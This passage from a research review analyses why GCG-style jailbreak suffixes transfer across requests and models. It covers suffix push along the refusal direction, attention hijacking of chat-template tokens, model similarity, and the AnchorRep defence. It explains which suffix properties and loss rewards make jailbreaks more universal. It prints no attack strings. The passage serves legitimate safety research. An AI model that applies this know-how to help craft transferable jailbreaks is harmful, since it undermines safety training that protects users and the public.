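Earlier research found that adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it reduces refusals of harmful ones. Ball and colleagues use the layer where the direction affects behaviour most. If $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the activation at the end of request $i$ and $\mathbf{a}_{ij}$ is the activation after adding suffix $j$, their three measures are

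$$s_i = \langle \mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{v}\rangle \qquad \text{(refusal connectivity)}$$

$$\Delta_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{v}\rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}_{ij}, \mathbf{v}\rangle \qquad \text{(suffix push)}$$

$$\delta_{ij} = \lVert (\mathbf{a}_{ij} - p(\mathbf{a}_{ij})) - (\mathbf{a}_i - p(\mathbf{a}_i)) \rVert \qquad \text{(orthogonal shift)}$$

where angle brackets mean a dot product and $p(\mathbf{a})$ is the part of $\mathbf{a}$ that lies along $\mathbf{v}$. Refusal connectivity describes the request alone. Suffix push is how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal, and orthogonal shift is how far it moves the activation in all other directions.

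Suppose a simplified model's activations contain two numbers, rather than the thousands in a real model. The refusal direction is (1, 0), and the simplified model refuses whenever the first number is above 2.

| Input | Activation | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request P | (4, 1) | – | – | refuses |
| P with suffix A | (1, 3) | 3 | 2 | answers |
| P with suffix B | (3, 5) | 1 | 4 | refuses |
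| Request Q | (2.5, 1) | – | – | refuses |
| Q with suffix A | (−0.5, 3) | 3 | 2 | answers |
| Q with suffix B | (1.5, 5) | 1 | 4 | answers |

Suffix A transfers because its push is large. Suffix B works only on Q, which has a lower refusal connectivity (2.5 against 4).

### What predicts transfer between requests

Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to predict which request-suffix pairs would produce a jailbreak, accounting for differences in how easy the requests were and how strong the suffixes were. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds of success when a measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

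| Measure | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the measures | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Suffix push has the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna. On Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in suffix push multiplies the odds of success by $e^{3.05}$, or about 21. With Qwen's fitted intercept, that raises the chance of success for a typical pair from about 3% to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises the chance from 0.14% to only 0.4%, so even a push that is large for that model rarely produces a jailbreak.

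On its own, refusal connectivity predicted transfer only on Vicuna. It became a significant predictor on Qwen and Llama 2 once the regression held the push fixed. In the example, B likewise has the same push on both requests but works on only one. Orthogonal shift on its own was associated with more transfer on all four models, but the sign of its coefficient in the joint regression varied between models.

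Similarity in meaning between two requests did little to predict whether a suffix that worked on one would work on the other. Ball and colleagues measured this similarity using both the model's own activations and a separate text-embedding model. More similar requests shared working suffixes slightly more often, but similarity explained at most 5% of the variation. Wertheizer and colleagues found that on Mistral, suffixes made for cybercrime requests worked on 48% of other cybercrime requests and 79% of requests about other illegal acts. An attacker therefore gains little by choosing a suffix made for the same topic as the new request.

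All these results are correlations, and suffix push is particularly hard to interpret. Ball and colleagues measure it just before the model starts its answer, when a model about to comply should show little sign of refusal. A large push could be the reason the suffix works, or an early sign that it has worked.

In the first of two interventions, Vicuna wrote ten rephrasings of each request. Rephrasings less aligned with the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which correspond to about 0.6% and 3% of the variation. The instructions to Vicuna also allowed hypothetical framings, which might help an attack for reasons unrelated to the refusal direction.

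The second intervention added a reward for suffix push, or for orthogonal shift, to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. At the best of six settings, the push reward raised successes from 552 to 855 out of 40,000, and the shift reward raised them from 29 to 53 out of 2,000. Both rewards did worse than ordinary GCG at their strongest settings. The totals seem to include tests of each suffix on the request it was optimized on, since 2,000 suffixes tried on all 20 requests make exactly 40,000 attempts. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from better direct attacks rather than better transfer.

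Ball and colleagues also tested suffixes across models. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which they describe as the more aligned model, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. Qwen was also much easier to break with its own suffixes, so this difference does not by itself show that searching on a harder model produces stronger suffixes. The fitted intercepts suggest that a typical Llama 3.2 suffix had about a 0.15% chance of success on a typical Qwen request, compared with 3% for a suffix made on Qwen. Suffix push and refusal connectivity again predicted success for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. There were too few successful transfers from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to identify any predictor.

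### Suffixes that take over the model's attention

A model's attention mechanism copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A few fixed formatting tokens, called the chat template, separate the user's message from the model's answer. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced how GCG suffixes affect these tokens.

Researchers collected 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, each optimised for one request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers call this percentage a suffix's universality. It measures cross-prompt transfer, and it varied widely even though every search had the same kind of objective.

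Researchers tested which path the attack depends on by taking 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocking attention from the suffix to different parts of the text that follows it. Blocking the path to the template tokens made the attacks fail almost every time, while blocking other paths did so only occasionally. To check whether the suffix was only supplying the compliant opening, they repeated the test with that opening already written into the reply. For most suffixes, blocking the template path still stopped over 60% of the attacks.

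They also tried the reverse on 300 pairs of successful and failed attacks on the same request, copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. These two interventions are good evidence that what reaches the template tokens causes the jailbreak, but they don't explain why some suffixes work on more requests than others.

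For that, the team measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from the suffix:

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{\langle \mathbf{Y}_{\text{suffix}}, \mathbf{Y}\rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{Y} \rVert^2}$$

where $\mathbf{Y}$ is the total attention output and $\mathbf{Y}_{\text{suffix}}$ is the suffix's contribution. If the suffix contributes (3, 0) and the request contributes (1, 1), the total is (4, 1), and the scores are 12/17 for the suffix and 5/17 for the request. GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the request's own contribution almost disappeared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. It might also account for suffix push, since a model has less reason to refuse if little information about the request reaches the template.

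More universal suffixes produced stronger hijacking. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 on Gemma (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62), and a smaller test on Qwen2.5 gave 0.62. The pattern also held among attacks that the model refused, so hijacking is not merely a by-product of success.

They then tested the cause by changing GCG's loss to reward attention from the template tokens to the suffix. Each search still used one request and took no more compute than before. The table shows the average universality of the resulting suffixes on other requests.

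| Model | Ordinary GCG | GCG with the attention reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% |

The gains on Gemma and Llama are large, but the gain on Qwen is about the size of the reported margins of error. The experiment is a cleaner test of transfer than the one by Ball and colleagues, because none of the requests used in the search were used in the test. The reward could still have changed other properties of the suffixes along with attention.

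Ben-Tov and colleagues also weakened hijacking directly, by scaling the strongest 1% of the user message's attention contributions down to a tenth of their size. On prompts chosen so that 60% initially succeeded, this reduced success to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by one percentage point at most. The attacks used existing suffixes, and an attacker who searched against the modified model might find others that avoid the protection.

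### Similarity between models

Suffix push and hijacking mostly concern transfer between requests. For transfer between models, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested 33 kinds of attack on 20 open models, which make 380 ordered pairs of source and target. Two factors together predicted transfer: the jailbreak's strength on the source model (its average judge score) and how similarly the two models represented harmless prompts. Persona prompts transferred much more often than prompts written in ciphers, which is consistent with the idea that ordinary language exploits what models have in common.

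The study followed up this correlation by fine-tuning one model on another's answers to harmless prompts, along with its own refusals to preserve its safety training. In the largest change, a Qwen2.5 model's similarity to a Gemma 2 model rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks, including GCG suffixes newly optimised on the fine-tuned model, then transferred better from that model to the one it had imitated. This supports the suggestion by Zou and colleagues that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT replies helped their suffixes work on GPT-3.5.

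However, similarity may not fully explain transfer. Similarity jumped early in fine-tuning and then levelled off, while transfer did not. The study suggests that the two differed because it measured similarity at only one layer. Another possibility is that imitating a model also copies its habits of phrasing, which could help a suffix transfer without making the activations more alike.

In 2026, Wertheizer and colleagues found that the relationship between model similarity and GCG transfer differed within and across model families. They gave pairs of models the same harmful requests and measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how far two models treat the same requests as alike. Within families, more similar pairs tended to have more transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Across families, they tended to have slightly less, with a correlation of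 −0.34.

The 0.91 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because 15 of the 26 pairs are in the Mistral family. The models in those pairs have almost identical representations, and each pair has more transfer than any of the other 11 when the two directions in the paper's results table are averaged. A measure that could only separate Mistral pairs from the rest would therefore reach a correlation of about 0.86. The team also dropped one Mistral-family model, Hermes-2, because suffixes transferred from it much better than to it. With Hermes-2 included, the correlation is 0.78.

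Differences in resistance between targets could also produce the negative correlation. Between 60% and 82% of attacks from each source succeeded against NeuralChat, a Mistral-family model, however dissimilar the source. The Llama family and the two Chinese models, Qwen and Yi, represent harmful requests quite similarly, but several of them resist nearly all attacks. Suffixes made on Llama 2 worked on 67% of requests to Zephyr, slightly more than Zephyr's own suffixes (65%), although the two models are not very similar. A fair test of similarity would compare different sources on the same target and subtract the requests that the target answers without a suffix.

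Even models from the same family do not always share weaknesses. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) optimised one suffix on 22 requests to Gemma-2-2B. The suffix worked on 7 of 22 new requests to that model, but on none of the original 22 when they were sent to Gemma-2-9B. *One Leak Away* (2025) used only the original Llama 2's activations to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned copy that the predictor had not seen, and was right about 75% of the time. That accuracy means little without the share of attacks that transferred, because always guessing "no" would also be 75% accurate if a quarter of them did.

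Outsiders cannot make any of these measurements on closed models, to which GCG attacks mostly transfer poorly. A few of Hofer and colleagues' Qwen injections worked on Gemini, so they suggest that Gemini may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than other commercial models do. They could not check this without access to Gemini's activations.

### AnchorRep and the limits of separating models

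If shared representations cause transfer, making a model's representations different should prevent it. Wertheizer and colleagues built a defence, AnchorRep, on this idea:

1. Choose a second model as the anchor and leave it unchanged.
2. Give both models the same harmful requests, and train the defended model to lower its CKA with the anchor.
3. At the same time, move its activations on harmful requests towards refusal, and keep its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original.

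The training uses only 30 harmful requests and no adversarial suffixes. With a Qwen model as the anchor, GCG suffixes made on 20 source models succeeded on Mistral 36% of the time before the training and 1.1% after it. Excluding suffixes made on Mistral itself, the rate fell from 34% to 1.0%. Most of the evidence comes from Mistral, because transfer success on the other four models tested was about 6% or less before the training. The gain was smaller on requests from HarmBench, where success on Mistral fell from 11.8% to 2.0%.

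The defence worked less well when attackers could search on the defended model. The table gives success rates for attacks run directly on each version. The embedding attack changes the numbers that represent the input tokens, not the text itself, so it needs the model's weights.

| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, defended | Vicuna, original | Vicuna, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 76% | 40% | 86% | 54% |
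| PAIR | 76% | 66% | 54% | 40% |
| TAP | 58% | 58% | 70% | 56% |
| AutoDAN | 76% | 2% | 48% | 10% |
| Embedding attack | 82% | 40% | 94% | 88% |

PAIR and TAP need only a model's replies, so an attacker without access to its internals could still jailbreak the defended Mistral on most requests with a few dozen queries. AnchorRep therefore mainly protects against ready-made suffixes. If defences like it became common, attackers would depend more on searches that are fast enough to repeat for each target.

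AnchorRep is an intervention, but it changes several things at once, and the team's control experiment weakens the explanation based on similarity. Transfer to Mistral still fell to zero when they removed the CKA term and kept the rest of the training. Without that term, the model's refusals of harmless requests that look harmful rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 points under the full defence. The CKA term seems to have reduced this side effect at the chosen setting, though a weaker setting made it worse. Stronger refusals could therefore explain the drop in transfer, even if the two models' representations were not separated.

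### Whether these effects need a long search

No study here compares the internal effects of fast and slow searches. Ball and colleagues and Ben-Tov and colleagues examined only GCG suffixes, not BEAST. Wertheizer and colleagues ran PAIR and TAP alongside GCG, but only as direct attacks, and they counted successes without comparing the activations each method produced. *From Stories to Features* (2026) used Faster-GCG and found that the suffixes moved the model's activations towards concepts such as harmful content and secret disclosure before the answer began. It did not compare these suffixes with ordinary GCG suffixes or measure how well they transferred.

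Ben-Tov and colleagues come closest to answering the question. Their collection includes suffixes taken from partway through GCG runs, but they do not report universality by step. They found that hijacking grew during the search, which suggests that stopping early would leave a suffix with weaker hijacking. But a search that started from a handwritten jailbreak instead of filler tokens had strong hijacking from the beginning and usually ended with more universal suffixes than ordinary GCG, so a good starting point may replace some of the search.

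Another experiment compared ten separate GCG searches on one request each with a single search on all ten requests, using the same total computation. At least one of the ten separate suffixes was more universal than the joint one in all three comparisons on Qwen, two of three on Llama, and none of three on Gemma. With the attention reward, this rose to eight of the nine comparisons across the models. An attacker would still have to work out which of the ten suffixes was best, but measuring hijacking takes only one forward pass per request and no generated text. The experiment varies how many requests each search covers, not how many steps it runs, so it is only indirect evidence about speed.

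Any link between speed and these internal effects is therefore an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. Hijacking grows as GCG runs, but suffixes from ten steps of GCG transferred between requests on Mistral almost as often as suffixes from 500 steps. BEAST might also produce the same push with different text. Researchers could test the link directly by measuring suffix push and hijacking for BEAST suffixes and for GCG suffixes saved at several steps, which would take far less computation than the searches.
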